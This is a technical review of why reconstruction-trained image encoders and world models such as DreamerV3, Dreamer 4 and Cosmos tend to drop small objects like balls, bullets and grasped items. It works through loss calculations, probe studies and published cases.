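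A ball that moves predictably takes little capacity to track. When it first appears, at any of 4,096 positions, encoding its position takes 8.3 nats. If the memory then holds its position and velocity, the model can predict its position in the next frame, and the image adds no new information. If the model can predict the position only to within one pixel in each direction, nine positions are possible, and the image has to supply 2.2 nats. A ball that jumps to a random position would require 8.3 nats every time.

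Training on sequences can move the ball up the ranking. In a single grey image, the ball's position removed 0.25 units of squared error per bit, against 7.68 for the first bit about the lamp. DreamerV3 trains on sequences of 64 frames. If the ball rolls predictably through all of them, the 12 bits for its position remove up to 192 units, or 16 per bit (leaving aside the few bits needed for its speed and direction). A lamp that flickers at random needs new bits in every frame, so it stays at 7.68. Sequences therefore raise the ranking of things that change predictably, as balls and tools often do, relative to backgrounds that keep changing unpredictably, such as a video playing behind the robot.

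### Whether the information penalty could remove the ball

The loss weights in DreamerV3 allow a rough check of whether the information penalty alone could make the latent code omit the ball. This check is a calculation for the invented ball, not a measurement on a trained model.

How much the loss rises when the model leaves out the ball depends on how the loss counts squared error. In the DreamerV3 paper, the squared-error loss has a factor of ½. Its predecessor, DreamerV2 (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020, *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*), used a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 for every pixel, which also gives half the squared error, summed over the image. DreamerV3's Minecraft images have 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 colour values, and the ball covers 12 pixels, or 36 of those values. If it differs from the table by 0.5 in all three colours, leaving it out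 adds ½ × 12 × 3 × 0.25 = 4.5 nats to the loss in every frame.

Encoding the ball's position from scratch adds a penalty of 0.1 × 8.3 = 0.83. Even if the ball jumps at random, encoding it lowers the reconstruction loss by more than five times that amount. If its movement is predictable to within a pixel, the penalty falls to 0.22, about a twentieth of the reduction in loss. The penalty therefore couldn't exclude the ball in the example, but it could exclude a ball that jumps at random and has a contrast below about 0.21, or one with a contrast of 0.5 that covers only one or two pixels.

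This result depends on the stop-gradients. Adding the two weights without accounting for them would give a penalty of 1.1 × 8.3 = 9.1 nats for encoding a jumping ball, and wrongly suggest that the model should leave it out. The result also depends on summing the squared error, because with averaging, encoding the ball would again barely reduce the reconstruction loss. Using a factor of 1 instead of ½ with the summed error would only double the reduction and strengthen the case for keeping the ball.

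DreamerV2's code also seems large enough to include the ball. It has 32 variables with 32 possible values each, so it can hold 160 bits per frame, and the ball needs 12. A complicated scene may have many other uses for those bits. But if a model with these loss weights loses a ball like this one in a simple scene, the more likely explanation is that training never found a precise code for its position. Neither the free nat nor the low weight on the KL term makes such a code easier to find.

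### Reward as a corrective

Reward prediction can favour an object of any size, but it adds only one term per frame to the loss, while the image term sums 12,288 squared errors. If the reconstruction gets the room's brightness wrong by 0.05 in every colour value, the image term grows by 15 nats.

DreamerV3 predicts a probability for each of a range of possible rewards, and its reward loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual one. If a reward arrives in one frame out of a hundred, when the ball drops into the cup, a model that uses only the reward's frequency has an average loss of 0.056 nats per frame. Information about the ball can therefore reduce the reward loss by at most that amount. Encoding the same ball reduces the pixel loss by 4.5 nats, so the pixel loss favors keeping it about 80 times as strongly as the reward loss does.

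Rewards that change gradually may help in a different way. Suppose the reward rises as the ball gets closer to the cup. A rough estimate of the ball's position then improves the reward prediction but barely reduces the pixel loss. Such a reward might get the encoder to start representing the position, after which refining the estimate would reduce the pixel loss enough for the encoder to learn it precisely. This would fit Seo and colleagues' finding that reward prediction helped so much, although they didn't test this mechanism.

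In early tests on Dreamer-style agents, however, the image loss mattered more than the reward loss. In 2020, Hafner and colleagues trained versions of DreamerV2 in which one of the two losses did not shape the codes, using 55 Atari games. Without the image loss, the agent did worse on 51 games, better on three and about the same on one. Its average score, as a share of the human world record and capped at 1 for each game, fell from 0.25 to 0.01. Without the reward loss, it did worse on 22 games, better on 15 and about the same on 18, and averaged 0.24. They suggested that codes which aren't specialised for past rewards may generalise better to new situations.

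So DreamerV2, like DreamerV3 after it, depended mainly on reconstruction, and the reward loss was nearly dispensable. The experiment is weaker evidence about small objects, since an average over 55 games can hide a few in which the reward loss kept something tiny in the latent representation. It also needn't conflict with Seo and colleagues' result. Their autoencoder learned from single images, and they suspect it depended so much on rewards because it lacked information about time.

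An agent without a decoder can depend on reward prediction to keep its codes from collapsing. In *Learning Representations for Pixel-Based Control*, Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021) studied such agents, which learned their codes by predicting the reward and the next code. When they removed the reward prediction on simulated control tasks with distracting backgrounds, the codes collapsed. An encoder can make the next code perfectly predictable by giving every image the same code, and the remaining loss did not prevent this.

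Tomar and colleagues point out that an encoder trained to predict reward can still collapse to a constant code if the agent receives zero reward for a long time, because a constant code predicts a constant reward perfectly. When a robot is learning to catch a ball in a cup, for example, the reward is zero until the first success, so the reward term does not train the encoder to represent the ball while the robot is finding out what to do with it. Tomar and colleagues argue that reconstruction can prevent the collapse, since a constant code reconstructs images badly. On a simulated ball-in-cup task, they found that reconstructing only the relevant part of the image on a black background was enough. They warn that reconstructing everything can do harm when the background is full of distractions.

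Even frequent rewards may not cover everything a task requires. When Tomar and colleagues replaced the small network that predicted the reward with a single linear layer, performance dropped significantly. They argue that the linear layer pushed the code to hold only what the reward depends on. For a walking robot, this may be just the position of its centre of mass, but choosing good movements requires the angles and speeds of all its joints.

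### The image encoder in Dreamer 4

The more recent Dreamer 4 no longer lets rewards shape the image encoder. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) train it in stages, mainly on recordings of people playing Minecraft. They first train an encoder and decoder on video alone, then freeze the encoder and train a second network to predict its codes, given the player's actions. Reward prediction comes after that and affects only the second network. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024, later revised), an overview of the field, also describes the training video as free of rewards.

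The encoder is a milder kind of masked autoencoder. For each image, the method draws a masking probability between 0 and 0.9 and hides that share of the patches, so some images stay almost complete. The loss is the mean squared error plus 0.2 times LPIPS, with both terms first rescaled to a similar size. LPIPS compares images by the features a separate neural network finds in them. The paper does not restrict the combined loss to the hidden patches.

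On that reading, most of the masking problem disappears. An object inside a single patch is visible 55% of the time on average, and the loss then includes it, so encoding its position reduces the loss. An object across four patches is completely hidden in only 13% of images, compared with 32% when the masking rate is fixed at 75%. Hafner and colleagues report that masking made the generated videos more spatially consistent, though they don't mention small objects specifically.

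Higher resolution makes a small object far easier to recognise, but does not increase its weight in a loss averaged over pixels. Dreamer 4 takes images of 360 by 640 pixels, which have about 56 times as many pixels as 64 by 64 images. A ball that covered 12 pixels at the lower resolution would cover about 675 at the higher one and spread over several patches of 16 by 16, but its share of the image would be the same.

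The encoder has a narrow layer but no KL penalty, so no penalty on information keeps a small object out of the code. But if the encoder does drop an object, later reward can't recover it, because the encoder is frozen and the second network receives only its codes. The second network is also trained on the squared error between predicted and actual codes, so an object that barely changes the code contributes little to that loss, even if the encoder has kept it. The paper doesn't test this second risk, which is inferred from the loss.

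Although the encoder was trained without rewards, a human player acting inside the model's predictions completed 14 of 16 Minecraft tasks, including placing blocks and switching tools. On a separate robotics dataset, operators could steer an imagined arm to pick up objects and press a ball onto a plate. Increasing the number of slots for the codes in the second network from 64 to 256 lowered a standard measure of the difference between generated and real video from 91 to 57.

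However, the small but important icons in the player's inventory were sometimes unclear or changed over time. DreamerV3 didn't have to read these icons, since it received the inventory as a list of numbers alongside the image. The encoder may have given the icons too little weight, or a second network may have failed to preserve them precisely from frame to frame. Decoding the encoder's codes for real frames, without any prediction, would help distinguish these causes.

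## Measurements on trained image encoders

The theory ranks features by how much squared error they remove. Whether this ranking harms performance on a task depends on which parts of an image the task requires. Balestriero and LeCun tested this by deleting parts of photographs before training a classifier.

### Strong and weak directions in photographs

They first computed the principal components of a set of images and wrote each image as a sum of those components. To keep the top subspace, they kept the strongest components up to a chosen share of the pixel variance and deleted the rest. For the bottom subspace, they started from the weakest components instead. Both methods produce images. They filtered the training and test images in the same way and trained a new classifier, a small convolutional network called ResNet9, on each filtered set.

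TinyImagenet consists of photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, in 200 classes. A classifier reached 45% accuracy on the top subspace, which holds 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% on the bottom subspace, which holds only 20%. (The shares total more than 100% because the subspaces overlap.) In photographs, the high-variance components are mostly broad areas of light and dark, while the low-variance ones carry edges and fine texture. An encoder that kept only the top subspace would have a low pixel loss, but a classifier could be more accurate using what the encoder discarded.

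The paper's title calls the features learned by reconstruction uninformative, which is too strong. Guessing among 200 classes gives 0.5% accuracy, so 45% reflects a lot of information. The comparison is also based on variance and ignores the number of directions in each subspace. Balestriero and LeCun note that the variance of natural images falls exponentially from one component to the next, so the bottom subspace must contain far more directions than the top one. A code with few dimensions couldn't hold the bottom subspace, whatever loss it was trained with.

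They also measured how much of the label information lies in the top k components, on a scale from 0 to 1, for seven datasets. On images without backgrounds, the top components worked well for classification even when k was only 20% of the number of pixel values. The score was lower for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, which has similar pictures but 10 classes instead of 100. On TinyImagenet, the score rose only in proportion to k and reached 1 only when k equaled the number of pixel values. In the filtering test, the bottom subspace gave the better classifier except on images without backgrounds.

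This is the expected result if varying backgrounds take up the strong directions. But it is weak evidence that the background is the cause, because the datasets also differ in resolution and in the number and kind of classes.

### Late learning and equal reconstruction errors

Balestriero and LeCun studied the order in which deep autoencoders learn these directions by measuring reconstructions from successive points in training along the principal components of the original images. Both convolutional and fully connected networks reconstructed the strong components accurately early in training, while the weak ones improved exponentially more slowly. The reconstructions therefore look good long before the code holds the details that help classification.

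Balestriero and LeCun trained autoencoders with several code sizes, each in two versions. One version learned only to reconstruct images. The other also had a linear classifier attached to its code, and the classification error helped train the encoder. Both versions reached the same pixel error on training and test images, but the second was far better at classification. Imagenet-10 accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90% at equal reconstruction error.

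The code had room for the class information, but including it made almost no difference to the pixel loss, so the loss put very little pressure on the reconstruction-only encoder to include it. In the pair examined most closely, the gap was also large with a nonlinear probe, so the information was probably absent from the reconstruction-only code and not just hard to read. The result doesn't show that two ordinary runs of the same autoencoder can differ by 40 points, because one encoder in each pair had access to labels.

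Corrupting the input can change which directions an autoencoder prefers, depending on the kind of corruption. Balestriero and LeCun worked this out for linear autoencoders that receive a damaged image and must reproduce the clean one. If the damage is Gaussian noise of variance s on every pixel, a direction with variance v ranks by

v² / (v + s)

This number rises with v for any s, so the same k directions are selected however strong the noise is. Adding Gaussian noise therefore can't help with any task in the linear case.

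Masking can reorder the directions. On CIFAR-100, it made the code better suited to classification, especially when the code was short. On ArabicDigits, where reconstruction already suited the task, masking blocks of 2 by 2 or 4 by 4 pixels made the fit worse, and only single-pixel masks did no harm. The right mask therefore depends on both the images and the task, which makes it hard to choose for an encoder that must be trained before the task is known.

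All the labels in these experiments are image classes, which can often be recognised from the fur or outline of an animal that fills half the frame. These details lie in weak directions, as a small ball does, but they appear in many places in the image, so masking favours them over the ball. Balestriero and LeCun's results therefore support the general claim that a representation can give low pixel error without being useful, but a test of small objects needs labels that give the objects' positions.

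### What probes and decoded images can show

Researchers usually test whether a code contains an object's position by training a probe on it, but a linear probe can understate what the code holds. *LeWorldModel* (2026) shows this for PLDM, a world model trained without reconstructing pixels. A linear probe predicted a block's position with a mean squared error of 0.031, while a small nonlinear network using the same codes had an error of 0.003. About nine tenths of the linear probe's error therefore came from the probe's simplicity rather than from missing information.

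Linear-probe accuracy can also be a poor guide to which of two encoders is better. He and colleagues found that the linear-probe accuracy of masked autoencoders was largely uncorrelated with their accuracy after fine-tuning. *Probing the State of the Art* (Resnick, Zhan and Bruna, 2019) found that encoders that did poorly on linear classification could do well at locating an activity within a video, and vice versa.

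A failed nonlinear probe is better evidence than a failed linear one that a code lacks the information, provided that the probe had enough data and the right input. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) probes the codes of several world models. For one model, whose codes describe a short stretch of video, it gives the probe three successive codes at once. It also reports each error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled answers, so a result near 100% means that the code did not help.

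Decoded pictures have similar limits as evidence of what a code contains. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes training a decoder on the frozen codes of *LeWorldModel*'s encoder, which has no decoder of its own. The pictures kept the main geometry of the scene and the agent's position, which is good evidence that the codes contain both. But this decoder was also trained with squared error, so it could omit a tiny object even if the code contains the object's position.

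Pictures decoded from a world model's predictions are even harder to interpret. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, show the ball disappearing from a long sequence that DreamerV3 generated without seeing further frames of the real game. The encoder may have left the ball out, the predictor may have lost it, or the decoder may have failed to draw it. Distinguishing these causes would require probing the codes of real frames and then the predicted codes.

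Even a successful probe doesn't measure how much weight the code gives the object. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of a model used to push a block to a target. A planner tries action sequences in the model and favors those whose final code is close to the code of a goal image. Scores from linear probes for scene state and for actions differed by at most 0.03 across the four versions (1 is perfect prediction), but the planner's success rate ranged from 49% to 93%. These models don't reconstruct pixels, so the result is a reason for caution about probes in general and isn't evidence against the pixel loss.

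### Small objects in 22 Atari games

*Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) reported the first broad test of how well image encoders capture object positions. An Atari 2600 console keeps the state of a game in 128 bytes of memory. The researchers used commented source code to identify which bytes held the position of the player, the ball, the enemies and so on, which gave them exact labels for every frame of 22 games. The labels cover 308 variables, 27 of which are coordinates of small objects such as balls and missiles.

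All the encoders used the same basic convolutional network and turned a frame of 160 by 210 grey pixels into 256 numbers. Two were trained to generate pixels, one as a VAE and the other by predicting the next frame. Two others, CPC and the team's own ST-DIM, were contrastive. They learned to tell frames that belong together in time from unrelated ones, without generating pixels. CPC works with whole-frame codes, while ST-DIM also compares small patches of the frames. For reference, the comparison included a network with random weights and a supervised one trained directly on the labels.

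They then froze the encoders and trained a linear classifier for each variable, on 35,000 frames, to predict its exact value out of 256. An answer that is off by one counts as wrong, so an encoder with a low score may still encode the approximate position. The scores below are F1 scores, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, averaged over games.

| Encoder | Small objects | Player's character | Other objects |
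|---|---|---|---|
| None (always guesses the commonest value) | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Random network | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| VAE | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Next-frame pixel prediction | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| CPC | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| ST-DIM | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Supervised | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Anand and colleagues attribute the pixel-based encoders' weakness on small objects to size, because a small object covers few pixels and getting them wrong adds little to the reconstruction loss. The deficit supports this explanation only if it is larger for small objects than for other features, since a uniform deficit would just show that these encoders are worse in general.

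The VAE does worst on small objects when its score is measured as a share of the distance from guessing to the supervised encoder's score. It covers 8% of that distance for small objects, 29% for the player's character and 38% for other objects. The raw shortfall from the supervised encoder is similar for small objects (0.48) and the player's character (0.49), and is 0.41 for other objects. But the small-object score had almost no room to fall further, since guessing already gives 0.14.

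The random network's scores undermine this as evidence about the pixel loss. That network covers 10%, 28% and 55% of the same distances, so small objects are hard to read even from an untrained network. Training the VAE added nothing for small objects or the player's character, and made the scores for other objects worse. In Pong, the VAE averaged 0.09 over all the variables, including the paddles and the score, while guessing gave 0.10 and the random network 0.17. The VAE missed the paddles as well as the ball, so object size doesn't explain its failure. Posterior collapse would produce this pattern, although the probe scores alone can't confirm it.

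Next-frame prediction is a better test because its encoder clearly learned something. It scores higher than CPC on the player's character (0.48 to 0.43) but lower on small objects (0.31 to 0.42). A deficit that was the same for every feature couldn't produce this reversal. The same reversal appears in the comparison with a version of ST-DIM that compares only whole frames, not patches, and scores 0.43 on the player's character and 0.37 on small objects.

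These reversals are the best support in the Atari data for the size explanation, but they are modest. When Anand and colleagues collected the frames with a trained agent instead of a random one, pixel prediction still beat CPC on the player's character, but by only 0.03, and lost on small objects by only 0.04. The columns also average over different games, since only 12 of the 22 have small-object variables. Anand and colleagues credit ST-DIM's patches for its success with small objects, but the patches seem to help about equally with everything, since removing them lowered the score by 0.14 for small objects, 0.15 for the player's character and 0.16 for other objects.

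Comparing features within one game, Boxing, avoids the problem of comparing different games. The two boxers fill much of the ring, while the clock and the scores are small digits. Pixel prediction scores 0.54 and ST-DIM 0.56 on the horizontal position of the player's boxer, but on the clock they score 0.27 and 0.92. Anand and colleagues conclude that pixel-based encoders tend to capture large objects with few possible states, while contrastive ones tend to capture features with many states, whatever their size on the screen. This agrees well with a ranking by error removed per bit, because the clock takes many values and covers few pixels. However, size alone can't explain the results, because pixel prediction scores 0.32 on the player's points and 0.58 on the opponent's, and both are small digits.

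The contrastive encoders also miss some features. CPC scores 0.79 on the clock but only 0.19 and 0.04 on the two coordinates of the player's boxer. The clock alone is enough to identify which frames belong together, so encoding the boxers does little to reduce CPC's loss. Replacing the pixel loss can therefore cause an encoder to miss different features instead.

Small objects can also become hard to recover from an encoder trained without a pixel loss. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games*, Meng, Goodwin and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with ST-DIM on 20 games and hid 40% of each frame from the probed encoder. Its small-object score fell from 0.53 to 0.21, and a supervised encoder given the same masked frames also scored 0.21. Meng and colleagues point out that a mask easily covers a small object completely, but the score for the player's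 character fell by the same amount, from 0.58 to 0.26. Training ST-DIM on masked frames from the start raised the small-object score to 0.47. The masking tests did not include a VAE or pixel prediction.

### Object size in recent world models

More recent probe studies rarely separate small objects from large ones. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026), for example, compares VideoMAE, a masked autoencoder for video that predicts pixels, with V-JEPA, which predicts codes. Linear probes on VideoMAE's codes could tell whether a clip was running forwards or backwards with 65.1% accuracy, compared with 80.8% for V-JEPA's. For the direction of motion, the figures were 95.7% and 98.8%. Both tests concern whole clips, so they don't show whether VideoMAE encodes small moving objects especially poorly.

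In *StarWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurement. They trained DreamerV3 on 64 by 64 pixel images in which a coloured object appears at a random position on a frame of real video. The position and background change at every step, while the agent's actions control the object's colour, size and shape. The rewards are random numbers, so predicting them can't teach the encoder to represent the object. The probes are nonlinear three-layer networks, so when they fail to recover a feature, that is stronger evidence that the feature is missing from the latent than a failure of the Atari probes.

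In one version, each image contains a large and a small shape. From DreamerV3's latent state, the probe identified the small object's shape only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four shapes. It did much better on the large object. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to a pixel loss that distributes capacity by area.

DreamerV3 still encoded the positions of both objects precisely, so it had lost the small object's outline but not its location. This makes sense under a pixel loss, because drawing an object in the wrong place gets all its pixels wrong, while drawing the wrong shape only affects the edge. In the version with a single object, a small circle covers 129 pixels and a small square 82. Confusing them gets about 47 pixels wrong, compared with 316 for the large circle and square. A robot that has to catch a ball mainly needs the ball's position, and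 this evidence suggests DreamerV3 can encode it. But the result may not hold for a 12-pixel ball, because the smallest object in the single-object version covers 53 pixels, more than four times as many.

The background took up some of the capacity. In another version, with 20 possible backgrounds, a probe identified the current background from DreamerV3's latent state with 82% accuracy, although the background had no bearing on anything the agent did. With a single object in the scene, DreamerV3's shape accuracy, averaged over object sizes, was 69% against the full range of video frames and 99.9% against plain white.

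The information penalty is an unlikely reason for the lost shapes. If the decoder can't tell a small circle from a small square and draws the 47 pixels where they differ halfway between the two, it adds about 4.4 nats to the loss, at a contrast of 0.5 in all three colours. Specifying one of four shapes takes at most 1.4 nats, and the penalty for this is smaller still because it has a low weight and the model can often predict the shape from the last action. Encoding the shape should therefore reduce the total loss. A more plausible reason is that the background, which is a new and detailed picture in every frame, competes with the shapes for space in a code of limited size. Incomplete training is also possible.

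Zhang and colleagues' own model, StarWM, identified both shapes at least 99% of the time from the same kind of images. The images therefore contained enough information to identify the shapes, and a latent state of this size can hold it. StarWM still reconstructs pixels, but it selects the parts of the image that enter the latent state with an attention mechanism trained to find whatever the agent controls. A separate code handles the background.

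However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because StarWM also takes its features from an 8 by 8 grid, while DreamerV3 first reduces the image to 4 by 4. A coarser grid could blur the outline of a small shape under any loss. In the single-object version, Zhang and colleagues also tested two changes separately: letting the reconstruction loss help train the attention, and removing the attention's special training signals. StarWM kept the shape almost perfectly both times. On simulated control tasks with randomly changing backgrounds, the same two changes made performance collapse. For the simple shapes, the architecture seems to matter more than which loss trains the attention.

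## Reported cases of missing balls, tools and other small objects

Several researchers have published examples of objects that are clearly visible in the original image but missing from the decoded one. The cases come from robot cameras, video games and synthetic video. Their causes seem to differ, and in at least one case the encoder's loss is unlikely to be the cause.

### A ping-pong ball, ears and road tiles

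The best-known example appears in a standard textbook, *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016). Its chapter *Representation Learning* shows a robot's camera image next to an autoencoder's reconstruction of it. A ping-pong ball is missing from the reconstruction, although the robot's task depended on where the ball was. According to the book, the same robot could handle larger objects such as baseballs.

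One proposed explanation for why an autoencoder reconstructs a baseball but omits a ping-pong ball is that it has limited capacity and is trained on squared error. A baseball is about 74 mm across and a ping-pong ball 40 mm, so at the same distance and contrast, the baseball covers about 3.4 times as many pixels and omitting it adds about 3.4 times as much error. If size is the whole explanation, the autoencoder's size cut-off must lie somewhere between the two.

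However, the baseball comparison is about what the robot could do. Goodfellow and colleagues show no reconstruction of a baseball and report no probe for either ball, so the code may have held the ping-pong ball's position without the decoder drawing it. Their explanation could be tested with a much larger code, which should bring the ball back if capacity was the problem. They list larger codes as one of two main strategies for scenes in which many things vary, but don't report trying this on the robot.

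The textbook credits the pictures to Chelsea Finn but doesn't identify the autoencoder. In their robot experiments, Finn and colleagues compared their autoencoder with two earlier kinds trained on the same images. The larger of the two reached a lower reconstruction loss than theirs, but both earlier kinds performed poorly on the robot tasks. This is another case where a low pixel loss didn't mean the code was useful, but it doesn't show that the earlier autoencoders lost small objects.

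*Representation Learning* also describes a case of missing ears, from Lotter and colleagues (2015). They trained a network to predict how a computer model of a human head looks from a given angle. With squared error alone, the predicted heads had no ears. The ears appeared when the training also included an adversarial loss, in which a second network learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that ears differ little in brightness from the skin around them, so leaving them out adds little to the squared error.

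A shortage of latent capacity explains the missing ears less convincingly than the missing ball. The position of an ear follows largely from the shape of the head and the viewing angle, so once the code contains those, drawing the ear takes little extra information. The network may have learned such a faint feature too slowly, or averaged over slightly different ear positions. The adversarial loss may also have changed only how the network draws, not what its code contains.

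In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained VAEs on frames from two games and used the codes as input for agents. The reconstructions included the detailed brick pattern on the walls of a game based on Doom, but lacked the road tiles in a car-racing game, which matter for driving. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute this to training the VAE separately from the agent, without information about which parts of the image the task needs.

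The background bricks and the tiles belong to different games, each with its own VAE, so the bricks can't have taken latent capacity from the tiles. The racing agent also solved its task despite the loss of the tiles, perhaps because the edges of the road were enough to steer by.

### Chickens and bullets in Atari games

*Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners* (Deac, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) describes an Atari experiment in which everything that moved seems to have disappeared from the reconstructions. The paper introduces XLVIN, an agent that plans by predicting the codes of future game states. Its encoder normally learns without reconstructing images. In a side experiment, the researchers trained the encoder with a VAE loss instead and found the resulting codes of no use to the agent. In their example from Freeway, a game in which the player guides a chicken across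 a busy road, the reconstructions "completely ignored the foreground", which in this game means the chicken and the traffic.

Deac and colleagues also report that most of the codes converged to a single point, which affects how to interpret the pictures. If nearly every frame has the same code, the best the decoder can do is draw the average frame. In Freeway, that average is an almost empty road, because the road stays still while the chicken and the cars move.

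The road can't have used capacity that the chicken needed, since a background that never changes needs none. Posterior collapse, which leaves the latent code nearly empty, seems a more likely explanation. The cars disappear too, even though they are bigger than the chicken, which fits this explanation. Lowering the weight of the KL penalty or the decoder noise would be a good test, but Deac and colleagues report neither, and they don't vary the size of any object. They note that their result agrees with Anand and colleagues' earlier finding that VAEs do badly on Atari games.

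Bullets in Space Invaders are small but important. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) trained an autoencoder to produce altered game frames that show people what would have to change for an agent to act differently. The encoder reduces each colour frame to 16 numbers, and the decoder also receives the agent's action probabilities. A missing bullet could make an altered frame misleading, because the bullet may be the reason for the agent's action.

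Olson and colleagues also attribute missing small objects to background pixels, which outweigh them in the loss. They kept the bullets by clipping the loss so that very small pixel errors no longer counted. They cite Alvernaz and Togelius (2017), who used an autoencoder to help an agent play Doom, on the difficulty generative models have in retaining small objects.

Another of their trials suggests how much a few pixels can matter to an agent. While looking for a subtle flaw to build into an agent, they hid different parts of the game from it. An agent that couldn't see the bullets spent most of the game sheltering under the barriers. Hiding the barriers made no difference, because the agent learned where they were. This trial removed objects directly from the agent's input, so it doesn't show what an autoencoder would drop. But it suggests that losing moving objects harms an agent's play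 more than losing fixed ones, and moving objects are also the ones that take up latent capacity.

### A ball that fades from video

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tested whether video models detect impossible events, such as a ball rolling through a brick obstacle or an object changing shape while out of sight. One of the models, Cosmos, uses an autoencoder, called a tokenizer, to turn video into codes and a second network to predict later codes from earlier ones.

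In one test video, a ball rolls towards an obstacle that will hide it. Bordes and colleagues passed nine frames through the tokenizer and decoded them again. At two frames per second, the ball faded from the reconstructions after a few frames, although it was still visible in the originals. The reconstructions involve no prediction, so either the tokenizer's encoder or its decoder lost the ball.

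Bordes and colleagues suggest that the tokenizer failed to preserve the ball because it was small, but they call this speculative. Their own comparison gives a reason for caution, because the ball in the same video was preserved better at six frames per second, though it still began to vanish as it approached the obstacle. The ball is the same size at the higher frame rate but moves only about a third as far between frames. If the tokenizer compresses neighbouring frames together, a ball that moves in small steps should take less information to encode than one that jumps. The comparison isn't a clean test of this either, because nine frames cover four seconds of video at the lower rate and only 1.3 seconds at the higher one, so the two runs show different stretches of the ball's path.

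Bordes and colleagues mention that the videos differ from Cosmos's training data, and that this and the low frame rate may have hurt its performance. An encoder that has rarely seen this kind of scene might fail to encode the ball even if it can encode small objects in more familiar scenes.

When Bordes and colleagues had Cosmos predict what came next, the ball didn't reappear from behind the obstacle at either frame rate. This fits its 49% accuracy on the main set of 1,012 videos, where guessing gives 50% and people scored 96%. But V-JEPA 2, which predicts codes and never reconstructs pixels, reached only 58%. On the same ball scene, an earlier V-JEPA model's surprise score was no higher when the ball failed to reappear than when it came back. The researchers think that retaining an object from almost 200 frames earlier was too hard for the model. Models without a pixel loss therefore fail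 this benchmark too, and the vanishing ball can't be the main reason current models do badly on it.

The same work contains evidence that Cosmos's predicted codes can hold more information about objects than a pixel comparison detects. Bordes and colleagues measure a model's surprise by how far its prediction is from what happens. For Cosmos, they could compare either the decoded pixels or the codes. On the original IntPhys benchmark, which has simpler scenes, comparing pixels gave results no better than chance, while comparing codes gave about 85% accuracy. One possible reason is that an object's unexpected disappearance changes few pixels, so ordinary errors in the rest of the frame can hide it.

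### A grasped object that disappears and returns

An object can also disappear after the encoder has captured it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Frozen Flows Forget*, using ODEWorld, a world model for robot arms. Its encoder is frozen and builds on DINOv2, an image network trained without labels. A second network, the flow, moves the starting image's code in small steps towards the code of a goal image. A frozen decoder turns the code at each step into a picture.

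The original flow never moved the object. Chen and colleagues then retrained it to match codes from recorded demonstrations. In one 64-step prediction, where the robot's task is to carry an object to a basket, the object is missing between steps 28 and 40, when the arm should be carrying it, and reappears only in the basket. The arm is also missing for most of the prediction. Since the arm is much larger than the object, small size alone can't explain the failure.

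Chen and colleagues blame how the flow was trained. A demonstration has up to 275 frames, but training compares the flow's codes with the real ones at only about five points. Between these points, the flow can leave everything still and then make all the changes at once. They measured 68% of the object's movement within three steps, and a single step moved it 36 pixels.

The first evidence that the encoder isn't at fault is that the decoder reproduced real frames from their codes with a quality of about 27 decibels. Frames late in a prediction reached only 19 to 20 decibels, which means about five or six times as much squared error. However, these figures cover whole frames, and a small object barely affects them. Leaving out an object of 10 by 10 pixels at a contrast of 0.5 would add 0.0004 to the mean squared error of a 256 by 256 image, while the error at 27 decibels is 0.002. The decoded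 real frames could therefore score about as well even if their codes lacked the object.

The repair provides better evidence. Chen and colleagues retrained only the flow, adding to its loss the pixel error of the decoded frames and an error in image features for broad regions of each frame. The encoder and decoder were unchanged, yet the object now remained in view for the whole prediction. The frozen decoder can therefore draw the object on its way to the basket if the flow supplies a suitable code. The retrained flow might produce codes that the encoder never would, so decoding the encoder's codes for the real frames from steps 28 to 40 would check the encoder more directly.

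In this case, adding a pixel loss may have helped to bring back a small object, although the region features may be partly or wholly responsible. Over 100 demonstrations, the new loss lowered the average pixel error in both pairs of training runs that Chen and colleagues compared. It spread the motion much more evenly over time in one pair, but slightly less evenly in the other.

They also warn against judging such models by pixel error alone, because when several futures are possible, a blurred, nearly still average of them gives a low error. Among the variants they trained, the kind with the lowest pixel error also made some of the stillest predictions.

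### From single cases to causes

One clear pair of pictures can prove that a trained system can lose an object its task depends on, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Goodfellow and colleagues chose the ping-pong ball to illustrate an argument. The fading ball comes from one video in a set of five simple scenes, the missing chicken from one of four games, and the grasped object from one demonstration. To estimate how often objects are lost, someone would have to pick frames at random and count those in which the object is missing. If 300 independent frames showed no failures, the true rate would probably be below 1%.

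A low-resolution input can also make an object vanish before the image reaches the encoder. A ball that covers 12 pixels of a 640 by 640 camera image covers about an eighth of a pixel once the image is shrunk to 64 by 64. At a contrast of 0.5, it changes that pixel by 0.06. This doesn't explain why the ping-pong ball and the ball in the Cosmos video disappeared, since both were visible in the input. Blur is harder to rule out in both cases, because a faint smear may not show up in a printed figure.

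Rarity in the training data is another possible cause, and it works differently from small size. Suppose the 12-pixel ball from the earlier example appears in only 1% of the training images. Encoding it then removes an average of 0.03 units of squared error per image instead of 3. But encoding it also takes fewer bits on average, because the code has to give a position only when there is a ball. The position takes an average of 0.12 bits per image instead of 12, and indicating whether the ball is present takes another 0.08. The error removed per bit drops only from 0.25 to 0.15, so the ball's priority in the best code hardly changes.

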